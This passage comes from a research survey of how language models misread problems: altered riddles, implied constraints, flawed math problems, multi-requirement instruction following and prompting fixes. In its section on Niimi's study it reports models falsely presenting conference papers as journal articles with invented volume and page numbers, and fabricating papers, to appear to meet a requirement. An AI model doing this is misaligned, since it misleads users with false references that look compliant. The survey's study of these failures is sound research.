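Another 32 of the altered problems have no solution, and models did especially badly on these. Without the unsolvable problems, o1's score on the altered set would be about 34 percent, so they are not the main cause either. All these models are from early 2025 or earlier.

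### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores, on 30 popular riddles with the trick removed. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

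Nine models answered each riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each. The table shows some of the results, in percent correct.

| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
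| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

People found the altered riddles easier, so confusing questions don't fully explain the models' failures. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version.

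It is less clear how many of the errors are misreadings. In 91 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick. A trick answer sometimes contradicts the text. In one altered riddle, a 5-metre rope ties a horse to a post and its food is 3 metres away, which rules out the original solution that the rope isn't tied to anything. In another, a cowboy leaves on Monday, and his horse could still be named Sunday. The researchers accepted that answer in their main results. Other altered riddles lack a clear answer, such as what has keys and can open locks (a locksmith, according to the answer key). The scores therefore measure a habit of looking for tricks, which leads to misreading only in some cases.

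### Everyday choices

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something similar without famous puzzles. They wrote 500 everyday questions with two options, in which a common association suggests one option but a fact in the prompt favours the other. In one, somebody documenting a toll error for their employer has to decide whether to give payroll the original receipt or a copy. Payroll scans receipts, but the toll agency gives refunds only for originals, so the expected answer is a copy.

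| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 182 | 36.4% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent, so DeepSeek's result is poor.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. For example, if payroll only scans the receipt, it could hand the original back. But if an expected answer were plainly wrong, all four models would probably fail that question, and they can have all failed on at most 18 questions, because Gemini failed no more than 18.

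The prompts also leave some conditions for the reader to infer. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brake battery, and the question is whether to tow the trailer to the inspection or walk over without it. The prompt includes the purpose of the visit but not the requirement that the trailer be present. A wrong answer could come from failing to infer this requirement rather than from dropping a stated condition.

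Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between cues. Their favourite example is a car wash 50 metres away. Should you walk there or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. They write the model's answer as a weighted average over the cues:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z, k, t).

Here z is the prompt, y an answer, k a cue such as "50 metres", and t the task the model associates with that cue, such as choosing how to travel. Associations that are more common in the training data get more weight. Suppose the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the distance cue, and the rest of the prompt makes the car wash cue five times as plausible. The odds are then 9 to 5, still in favour of the distance cue, so the model will tend to answer "walk".

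This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish it. Its main theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two cues at all, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The researchers relax this assumption in an appendix and acknowledge that they did not measure the training frequencies or the weights inside the models.

A second test is evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which models just favour whatever was most common in training. Models had to choose which of two similar scientists fitted a description, where one fact ruled out one of them. They made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas the simplest version implies they should have made more. The researchers suggest that the misleading associations are narrower, such as between a scientist and a particular award.

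### When the condition is only implied

The car wash problem never states that the car must be at the car wash, because everyone knows it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested 14 models on many problems of this kind. The models scored an average of 61.5 percent when something had to be present at the destination, and between 82 and 93 percent for other kinds of unstated constraint. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average of 40 percent on a similar category.

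A model that answers "walk" has failed to supply a fact that any reader knows, like a solver who forgets that a foot has 12 inches in the problem about Tracy's wire. It hasn't dropped a stated condition, but the problem does state a goal, which is to wash the car. If the model only compares which way of getting there is quicker, it has misread the problem by answering a different question. An answer without reasons doesn't show whether this happened, so it seems best to count these errors separately from misreadings of stated conditions.

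A correct answer is ambiguous too, because a model might say "drive" out of habit. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, therefore wrote four versions of each of 100 scenarios. For the car wash, they might be:

- **Implied:** You want to wash your car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive?
- **Removed:** You only want to ask about prices at the car wash.
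- **Stated:** The implied version, plus a sentence saying that the car has to be at the car wash.
- **Filler:** The implied version, plus a neutral sentence of similar length.

They ran these on 14 models. Here are five of the results, in percent correct.

| Model | Implied | Removed | Stated | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 | 79.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 63.2 |
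| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 |

Seven models, including the first three in the table, did at least 10 points worse when the constraint was removed. They tended to answer as if it still applied. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B often ignored the constraint when it did apply. The other five models did about equally well on both versions.

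Li, Krishnan and Padman also cite an earlier result from *The Model Says Walk*, in which 12 of 14 models did worse when the constraint was removed, by up to 39 points. In their own data, 11 of 14 did worse, by up to 29 points. Either way, a score on the implied version alone overstates the models' ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.6 percent on that version, but had only a 52 percent chance of getting a scenario right both with the constraint implied and with it removed.

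Walking to the car wash is the more serious error, because you can't wash the car if you arrive without it. Driving 50 metres to ask about prices is only wasteful, so some of the answers counted as wrong in the version with the condition removed may be matters of taste.

With extended thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 22 percent or less on the removed version. This is hard to believe, because choosing at random between walking and driving would score higher. The models may have invented obstacles while reasoning, but the low scores could also come from marking errors, since a single model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers.

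The stated version is the closest to an ordinary test of misreading, because a model that fails it has ignored a condition in the text. The 14 models failed it between 3 and 14 percent of the time. All of them did worse with the filler than without it, so irrelevant sentences lower accuracy here, as they do in grade-school mathematics. The researchers measure the benefit of stating the constraint against the filler version, which makes the benefit look larger than it does against the implied version. For GPT-5.4 it is 21.5 points against the filler version and 11.6 points against the implied version.

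### Looking for the constraint inside two models

The paper's title claims that, internally, the models know the constraint but don't use it. The evidence comes from two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B did equally well on the implied and removed versions.

The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They trained it to identify, from the state at the end of the prompt, whether the prompt was the implied or the removed version. On scenarios not used in training, the probe was right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 88.0 percent for GPT-OSS. The researchers conclude that both models represent the constraint internally.

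That conclusion is too strong, because the two versions also differ in their wording. The probe may have detected that difference even if the model had not worked out that the car must be present. Its output was only weakly correlated with the model's preference for the correct answer (0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS, where 1 would be perfect). This could happen if the models knew the constraint but failed to use it, or if the probe had found something irrelevant to the decision.

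Activation patching is a better test because it changes the model's state and measures the effect. The researchers ran each model on the stated version, then copied its internal state at the end of the prompt, at one layer, into a run on the implied version. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. In Qwen, the average difference rose from 1.4 to 7.8, equivalent to odds rising from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. Copying the state into the removed version had little effect, which suggests that the copied state didn't just contain the answer "drive".

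The patch changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS. The researchers call this a textbook case of information that is present in a model but doesn't reach its decision.

Neither result is conclusive. The state copied into Qwen came from a prompt that gave the constraint explicitly, so the experiment shows that Qwen can use the constraint once it has it, but not that Qwen already had it when the prompt only implied it. Stating the constraint in the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 76.5 to 94.1 percent, so the information must affect that model's decision. It may do so through other layers or other words, which a patch at one layer and one position would miss.

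### Missing and impossible premises

Sometimes an altered problem has no valid answer, because a fact is missing or the facts contradict each other, and a good solver should point this out. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do so with FaultyMath, a set of 363 faulty problems that GPT-4 had made from MATH problems. The best of ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected the fault in 33 percent of them, and Llama 3 70B in only 7 percent. The researchers deliberately made the set hard by keeping only problems whose faults GPT-4 had at first failed to detect.

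In one problem, 8 pounds of feathers and 2 ounces of gold cost $932, and 14 pounds of feathers and 3 ounces of gold also cost $932. How much do 5 pounds of feathers and 5 ounces of gold cost? GPT-4 Turbo answered $5,825. Writing f for the price of a pound of feathers and g for an ounce of gold, the conditions are

8f + 2g = 932 and 14f + 3g = 932.

These give f = −233 and g = 1,398, so the total is 5 × (1,398 − 233) = $5,825. GPT-4 Turbo's answer fits the stated conditions, but the model failed to notice that the price of feathers can't be negative. A model can therefore accept a faulty problem without misreading it, so the number of faulty problems it accepts doesn't measure how often it misreads. Gemini's answer to the same problem, $1,160, does not fit the conditions.

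*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with its sound original. A judge model gave each reply 1 point for identifying the flaw clearly, half a point for identifying it partly, and nothing for missing it. GPT-4o averaged 0.61, DeepSeek-R1 0.82 and Grok 3 with reasoning 0.89. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged 0.27 although it solved 89 percent of the originals. GPT-4o scored almost the same on problems whose originals it could solve, so weak mathematics doesn't explain its failures to identify flaws.

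DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.82 on the newer set but recognised only 3 percent of the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench. The scoring differs, but the kind of flaw probably explains more of the gap. Many contradictions in the newer set appear during the calculation, for instance when somebody ends up with a negative amount of money. The RoR-Bench problems closely resemble famous puzzles, such as finding the odd ball with a balance, except that the balance is inaccurate. A model that follows the usual method will reach an answer without meeting a contradiction.

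Reasoning models noticed more flaws, but they also tended to overthink. Phrases such as "rethink" became much more common in their replies to flawed problems. In one problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him $200 short. One reasoning model repeatedly revised its solution for more than 14,000 tokens, although the simple answer of −$200 seems acceptable, since Zaid could have savings.

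Neither benchmark measures how often models repair a problem by changing or adding a condition, as Anthropic's models sometimes did with Yang and Wang's impossible engineering problems.

Asking models to be critical improves their scores on flawed problems but lowers their accuracy on sound ones. When Ma and colleagues told the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B to solve the problems "with criticism", its score on flawed problems rose from 43.6 to 66.9 percent, while its accuracy on sound ones fell from 88.4 to 87.0 percent. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 6.4 points on flawed problems and lost 2.1 on sound ones.

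The researchers consider this loss acceptable, but whether it is depends on how many problems are flawed. If a good objection to a flawed problem is worth as much as a correct answer to a sound one, the instruction helps Qwen overall when more than about 6 percent of problems are flawed, and the other model only when more than about 24 percent are.

### Overlooked, unused or taken for a typing error

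A model might give the familiar answer to an altered problem for at least three reasons. It may have missed the change, registered it but followed the familiar method anyway, or treated it as the user's typing error. In each case the solution uses a condition that the problem doesn't contain, so it is a misreading unless the model says that it is correcting the problem.

Yan and colleagues tested the third explanation by telling models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 points on average, though o1 gained 11, so suspected typing errors seem to explain a minority of the failures. Their role may be even smaller than the 5 points suggest, because the instruction could also have made models more attentive. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from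 82 to 44 percent. Models given the instruction often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing what it means for a game to be "fair".

The best evidence that models take in a condition without using it comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and 80 versions of classic puzzles. A judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and decided whether the model had understood the conditions. On the puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 passed this check in 97 percent of its attempts but gave the right answer in only 51 percent. These figures imply that about 95 percent of its wrong answers came from attempts that had passed. For Qwen3-32B on altered problems from the AIME competition, the share was about 73 percent.

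One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, whose numbers grow every month. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there are never more than two rabbits. A reasoning model noticed this condition but dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and gave the usual Fibonacci answer. Another puzzle includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typing error.

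Longer reasoning often lowered accuracy. Qwen3-32B solved 68 percent of the altered puzzles without extended reasoning and 37 percent with it. This may not hold for newer models, since all the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

A model can repeat a condition without understanding what follows from it, and the judge may have counted such repetition as understanding. The judge could also see only the reasoning that a model showed. It found that o3-mini had understood the puzzles in only 62.5 percent of attempts, but o3-mini hides its chain of thought, so the true figure may be higher.

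It is harder to show that a model never took in the change. People do make this mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test for models. A question that a model got wrong is reworded, without adding information, to see whether the model ever answers correctly. If it does, the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

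The test could help with altered puzzles, but one success is weak evidence. The two models studied most closely answered a typical question in this group correctly in only 13 to 17 percent of its rewordings, and a guess would often succeed on a question with two options. A more informative comparison would put the same altered condition into an unfamiliar problem. If a model answers correctly that two boats sailing apart on an invented lake will never meet, but gets the same question about the two cars wrong, it can apply the condition, and familiarity with the original puzzle is the likely cause of the error.

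## Counting dropped requirements in instructions with several parts

Prompts often state requirements for the answer, such as a word limit or a list of points to cover. Researchers can check each requirement separately in the finished answer, so dropped requirements are easier to count than dropped conditions in a word problem. The conditions in a word problem are all used to compute one number, so researchers have to work out from the model's steps which one it dropped.

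The count does not show why a requirement was not met. Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words and a model writes 112. The model may have misread the limit, forgotten it, prioritized something else, or tried to follow it and miscounted. In the last case, it did not misread anything.

### Scoring each requirement or the whole answer

The simplest score is the share of all requirements that the answers meet. An all-or-nothing score counts an answer as a success only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. If vⱼ is 1 when an answer meets requirement j and 0 when it doesn't, an answer to a prompt with k requirements passes when

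v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ = 1.

The gap between the per-requirement score and the all-or-nothing score grows as requirements are added. A model that meets each requirement 90 percent of the time will meet all three in a set of three 73 percent of the time if its failures are independent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and all ten in a set of ten only 35 percent of the time. A falling all-or-nothing score therefore doesn't show that the model handles each requirement less well.

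Failures may not be independent, though. In the example with three requirements, the all-or-nothing score could be as low as 70 percent if no answer fails more than one requirement, or as high as 90 percent if the same answers fail all three.

The share of requirements met and the share of prompts passed stay close when prompts contain few requirements. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 834 checkable requirements, such as using no commas. Without extended reasoning, the model met 82 percent of the requirements and passed 76 percent of the prompts.

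Researchers can also score the requirements separately from the task itself. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that run errands across simulated services such as email and calendars. On tasks with extra instructions about how to proceed, 30.6 percent of the failed attempts achieved the requested outcome but broke an instruction. The 12 models tested included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. The task writers chose instructions meant to make a strong model fail, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens with everyday requests.

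### ComplexIF: one to three requirements

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds requirements along the way. In one task, the user asks for a poem that quotes three words and follows each with an unquoted explanation. Two messages later, the user adds that every sentence after the first must open with the word that ended the one before it. The final message only asks for a more elegant version, but both requirements still apply. *COMPLEXIF* scores only the reply to that last message.

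A program checks the replies to 1,245 of the tasks, which have one to three requirements each. Another 1,471 tasks have up to 20 requirements each, many about matters such as tone or audience, and judge models check most of these requirements. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the tasks checked by a program, meeting 62 percent of the requirements and passing 48 percent of the tasks. The average model met 37.5 percent of the requirements and passed 25.1 percent of the tasks. On average, 33.5 percent of models solved a task with one requirement, 21.7 percent solved a task with two, and 13.7 percent solved a task with three.

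Models pass more of these tasks than they would if they failed each requirement independently. In the tasks with three requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3 percent of the requirements. If its failures were independent, it would pass 7.6 percent of those tasks (0.423³), but it passed 15.3 percent. All 14 models exceeded the rate expected under independence, on average by 3.0 percentage points with two requirements and 6.0 points with three.

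Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose a model meets each requirement 60 percent of the time in easy tasks and 20 percent of the time in hard ones, half the tasks are of each kind, and failures within each task are independent. Its average is 40 percent, so we would predict that it meets three requirements together 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). It actually meets all three 11.2 percent of the time, the average of 0.6³ and 0.2³. Beating the prediction therefore doesn't mean that meeting one requirement helps a model meet another.

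The researchers also found that models met individual requirements about as often in tasks with three requirements as in tasks with one. They conclude that the difficulty lies in meeting several at once. Their selection of tasks may have contributed to this result, because they kept a task with three requirements only if a strong model could meet all three together. This probably removed more of the hard requirements from longer tasks than from shorter ones.

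On the tasks graded by judge models, the 14 models met 90.6 percent of the requirements but passed only 53 to 77 percent of the tasks. An all-or-nothing score also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrong verdict fails the whole answer. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Judges agreed only moderately on single requirements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64.

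### Up to twelve requirements

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 4,527 prompts, each with 1 to 12 requirements from a pool of 36 types. Programs checked every requirement. Models passed 71 percent of the prompts with one requirement. On prompts with eight, they met 41 percent of the individual requirements but met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed more than half the prompts until there were seven requirements, while 12 of the 15 models had fallen below half by three requirements.

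Here the success rate for individual requirements fell too, following

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

Each additional requirement thus reduced the rate by about 8 percent of its previous value. Vasileva did not select prompts by whether a model could solve them, so this is better evidence than ComplexIF that extra requirements make each one harder to meet. Some of the scores are also too low because the program could score a model's reasoning as part of its answer when the model failed to mark where the answer began.

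Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between pairs of requirements is only 0.07. But weak correlations can add up across many requirements. If failures were independent, the models would pass an average of 1.5 percent of prompts with eight requirements (each model's pass rate for individual requirements, raised to the eighth power). The actual rate was almost four times as high.

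The strongest correlations were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. If a model writes six sentences, it breaks both a requirement for five sentences and a requirement that the sentences' first letters spell DREAM. A count of unmet requirements can therefore overstate the number of separate mistakes.

### Understanding a requirement and keeping to it

Vasileva's programs also gave partial scores. An answer of 48 words gets 0.96 if the target is 50, although it fails the strict check. Vasileva subtracts the strict pass rate from the average partial score, calls the result the comprehension-maintenance gap, and takes a large gap as a sign that models understand a requirement but fail to keep to it. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for describing a scene in a set data format and 50.2 points for using no word twice, where the average partial score was 78.6 percent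 and the strict pass rate was 28.4 percent.

One prompt asks for seven sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, so that the first has as many words as the seventh, the second as many as the sixth, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus read the requirement correctly. It drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected some of its errors, but its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one word.

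Llama 3.1 405B passed the same test by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order after the fourth. This meets the requirement as written but is probably not what a user would want.

The partial score is a poor measure of understanding in this case, because Claude's answer scored only 0.33 although its working is evidence that it understood. For other requirements, the partial score can be high even when a model missed the requirement. A writer who never saw a ban on the letter "k" would still use other letters almost all the time, and so would score well. On a set of prompts that were impossible to satisfy in full, models averaged 98.4 percent on the partial score for avoiding a letter, but only 32.9 percent of the answers avoided it completely.

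A fairer measure would compare these answers with answers to the same prompt without the ban. If the letter appears less often with the ban, the model has registered the ban at least in part. Similarly, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats partial suppression of unwanted output as a sign that a model understood a negative instruction even though it broke it.

Programs can also reject answers that meet the requirement. An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark found problems with about 10 percent of the recorded failures. In some, the model had avoided the letter "j" in its answer but then added a note saying so, and the note contained a "j". Scoring only the text marked as the answer removed most of these errors.

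### Meeting a requirement by changing the facts

An answer can also appear to meet a requirement because the model has falsified something. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous articles from peer-reviewed journals on each of 25 topics in computer science. This requirement was hard to meet because many of the field's best-known papers appeared at conferences. The prompt also told the models to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and to add no explanation, so they could not say that they knew too few suitable articles.

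Twenty students looked up the references. The table shows the results with and without reasoning, in percent. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so "without" means the minimal setting for Gemini. The last row is the remainder, which should be mostly real journal articles, some with minor errors.

| Reference | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with | Gemini, without | Gemini, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
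| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper, falsely given as a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Remainder | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

One reference generated with reasoning listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article with false volume and page numbers. A program that checked only for a journal name would count this as a success.

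Most of the improvement in reasoning models seems genuine, although Niimi concludes that they replace open violations with distortions that are harder to detect. This replacement did happen in some cases, but for GPT-5.2, open violations fell by 61.6 points while false and invented references together rose by only 8.8 points. For Gemini, open violations fell by 40 points and false and invented references rose by 12 points.

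A model that had overlooked the word "journal" would have had little reason to misstate where Autoformer was published, so the models that gave false references probably read the requirement and put it ahead of accuracy. The papers openly listed as conference papers are more ambiguous, since the models may have overlooked the requirement or favored familiar papers.

### Misread, forgotten, outweighed or missed

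An unmet requirement is compatible with all four explanations. Further observations can help to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Misread | The answer repeatedly meets a different requirement, such as *at least* 100 words instead of *at most* 100 |
| Forgotten | The model meets the requirement when it comes just before the answer, but not when it comes many messages earlier |
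| Outweighed | The model can meet each of two requirements alone, but drops the same one whenever they conflict |
| Attempted and missed | The working shows an attempt, or the answer comes much closer than it would without the requirement |

ComplexIF provides some evidence against forgetting. In conversations with four to ten user messages, models met requirements from the first message about as often as those from just before the final reply. Accuracy may fall in longer conversations, as it did in a 50-turn study that Xu and colleagues cite.

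To see which requirements models drop, Vasileva wrote contradictory prompts, such as ones that ban the letter "e" but require the word "telephone". Models included the required words in 73 to 100 percent of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7 percent. Forgetting would not produce such a consistent choice. But including one word is easier than avoiding a common letter throughout, so the choice may reflect difficulty as well as priority.

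Near misses are often easier to interpret than complete omissions. In the poem task, Claude Opus 4.6 linked two of its three pairs of sentences correctly but followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light", so it had plainly tried to meet the requirement. A refusal can also show that the model registered the requirement. Vasileva found that in 989 of 5,267 recorded failures to avoid a letter, the model had declined to write the text and used the letter in its explanation.

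A model's reasoning can show that it considered a requirement, but not that its answer will meet it. Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to score how closely the reasoning of Qwen3 models related to each requirement. For requirements that involve counting or planning across the whole answer, the correlation between these scores and success in meeting the requirement was only about 0.02.

Misreading is the hardest of the four to establish, and none of these studies tests for it directly. Asking the model to restate the requirement may not reveal a misreading, because models can follow rules that they cannot report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training raised compliance with a set of rules from 4 to 90 percent while making the model worse at stating them. The model learned those rules in training, so the result may not apply to rules in a prompt.

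Repeating a prompt helps separate consistent failures from chance ones. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt, their success rate rose only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent. Many of the failures therefore recur, perhaps because the model keeps misreading the requirement or can't meet it.

A reply doesn't always show why the model failed to follow an instruction. In a ComplexIF task, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, limits the model's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and tells it to acknowledge this if asked about later ones. The user's fifth message asks for the latest hashtags in June 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presents its advice as current. The instruction may have lost its influence over the course of the conversation, or the user's request may have overridden it. A researcher could test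 these explanations by asking the same question in the first message, or by asking about hashtags without insisting on the latest ones, and seeing which change makes the model follow the instruction.

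## Prompts and training meant to prevent misreading

If a model loses points by misreading problems, a prompt that makes it read more carefully should raise its score. Researchers have tried having the model extract the question and the facts before solving, giving it a checklist, showing it the problem twice, and having it write a structured description of the problem first. Scores often rise, but these prompts also change how much text the model processes and writes, so a higher score alone does not show that the model misread less.

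### Extracting the question and the facts

Zhong and colleagues called their method DUP, for "Deeply Understanding the Problems". For each word problem, it sends the model three prompts:

1. The problem, followed by "Please extract core question, only the most comprehensive and detailed one!"
2. The problem and the core question, with an instruction to list only the most useful information for answering it.
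3. The problem again, the list as a hint, the core question, and an instruction to understand all this and then solve the problem step by step.

In one example, the model must work out how many chairs are empty at a party that has 10 sets of tables with 6 chairs each and 11 people sitting down. The "core question" that the model extracts contains all three numbers, and so does the list. The final prompt therefore gives every condition three times, so part of what DUP does is repeat the conditions.

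DUP raised GPT-4's score on GSM8K from 94.6 to 97.1 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 78.9 to 82.3 percent. For GPT-4, this reduced the number of wrong answers from 71 to 38, a net gain of 33. DUP could have corrected at most 71 answers and made at most 38 others wrong, so at most 109 changed. The gain is therefore at least 33 / √109, or about 3.2 standard errors, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

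These results are now dated. OpenAI's o3 missed at most 17 of 1,000 GSM8K questions in 2025. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 84.2 percent with an ordinary prompt, which is higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with DUP.

Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with some of the stages left out. The scores are in percent.

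| Stages used | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Core question | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| List of information | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| Final instruction | 80.3 | 54.7 |
| Core question and list | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| Core question and final instruction | 80.8 | 56.2 |
| List and final instruction | 81.7 | 58.2 |
| All three | 82.3 | 60.2 |

DUP's final instruction alone, with nothing extracted, scored 80.3 percent on GSM8K, compared with 78.9 percent for an ordinary request to think step by step. So 1.4 points of DUP's 3.4-point gain came without extraction. The core question contributed least, as leaving it out lowered the score by 0.6 points, or about eight questions.

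The hand-labelled errors don't suggest that DUP worked mainly by improving comprehension. In a sample of 300 questions, errors of understanding fell from 64 to 39 (39 percent), while all other errors fell from 18 to 5 (72 percent), so misunderstandings made up a larger share of the errors than before. The sample also looks unrepresentative, because its wrong answers fell by 38, while the gain on the full test set would predict a fall of about 10.

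Changing the model that extracts the content gives better evidence that the content matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more correct answers when GPT-4 wrote the core question and the list of useful facts, and fewer when Llama 2 70B wrote them. But GPT-4 may also have done some of the reasoning when it chose which facts were useful.

### A checklist based on observed errors

Yoshida and colleagues turned the most common errors in their count into five questions for the model to consider at each step:

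- Has it extracted all the conditions in the text?
- Has it introduced any assumptions that the problem does not state?
- Has it verified the prerequisites of the theorems and formulas it uses?
- Does the solution satisfy all the problem's conditions?
- Is it clear what each step does and why it is valid?

The prompt also tells the model not to write out checks it has passed, so a reply may not show whether the model made them.

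The researchers compared the checklist with an ordinary prompt, a request to pay particular attention, and two general questions about whether the steps were valid and whether the model had understood the problem. They ran three models ten times each on 4,300 MATH problems. The table gives the average number of wrong answers.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
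| Ordinary | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| "Pay attention" | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two general questions | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Checklist | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, the checklist raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for Llama, 5.8 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. It beat every other prompt on all three models, with p-values of 0.021 or less. These tests compare repeated runs on the same problems, so they show that the gains are not run-to-run noise, but they don't show that the gains would carry over to other problems. The researchers chose the wording using 700 separate problems, but they had found the original errors by running Llama on the whole set, including the 4,300 problems used here.

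Qwen's large gain needs a different explanation from the other two. The two general questions alone produced 87 percent of it, so the details of the checklist added little. Qwen's results with the ordinary prompt also varied widely between runs. The researchers limited replies to 8,192 tokens and required the final answer to match the key exactly, so the extra instructions may have helped Qwen finish within the limit or format its answers correctly.

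A prompt can help a model finish within its token limit. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini Reasoning 60 questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens. A shorter prompt that asked for brief working raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 40. It corrected 14 answers and made 2 wrong. In 12 of the 14 corrected cases, the model had run out of tokens with the longer prompt but not with the shorter one.

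Yoshida and colleagues did not classify the errors again after adding the checklist, so it is unclear whether misreadings in particular became rarer. They give one example where a misreading disappeared. In the problem about a friend with at least 200 eggs, Llama again answered 157 when told to pay attention. With the checklist, it restated the minimum, rejected 157 and gave the correct answer, 313.

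### Showing the problem twice

Most language models process text in one direction, so when they process the i-th token of a prompt, they can use only tokens 1 to i. A word problem usually ends with its question, so the model processes "eats 2 of them" in the lollipop problem before it reaches the question about bags.

Repeating the problem lets the model process each condition in light of the question. If the problem has n tokens, the second copy of token i is at position n + i, where the model can use the whole first copy. The second "eats 2 of them" therefore comes after the first copy of the question. Repetition adds no new information, since the model could already use the full prompt when writing its answer.

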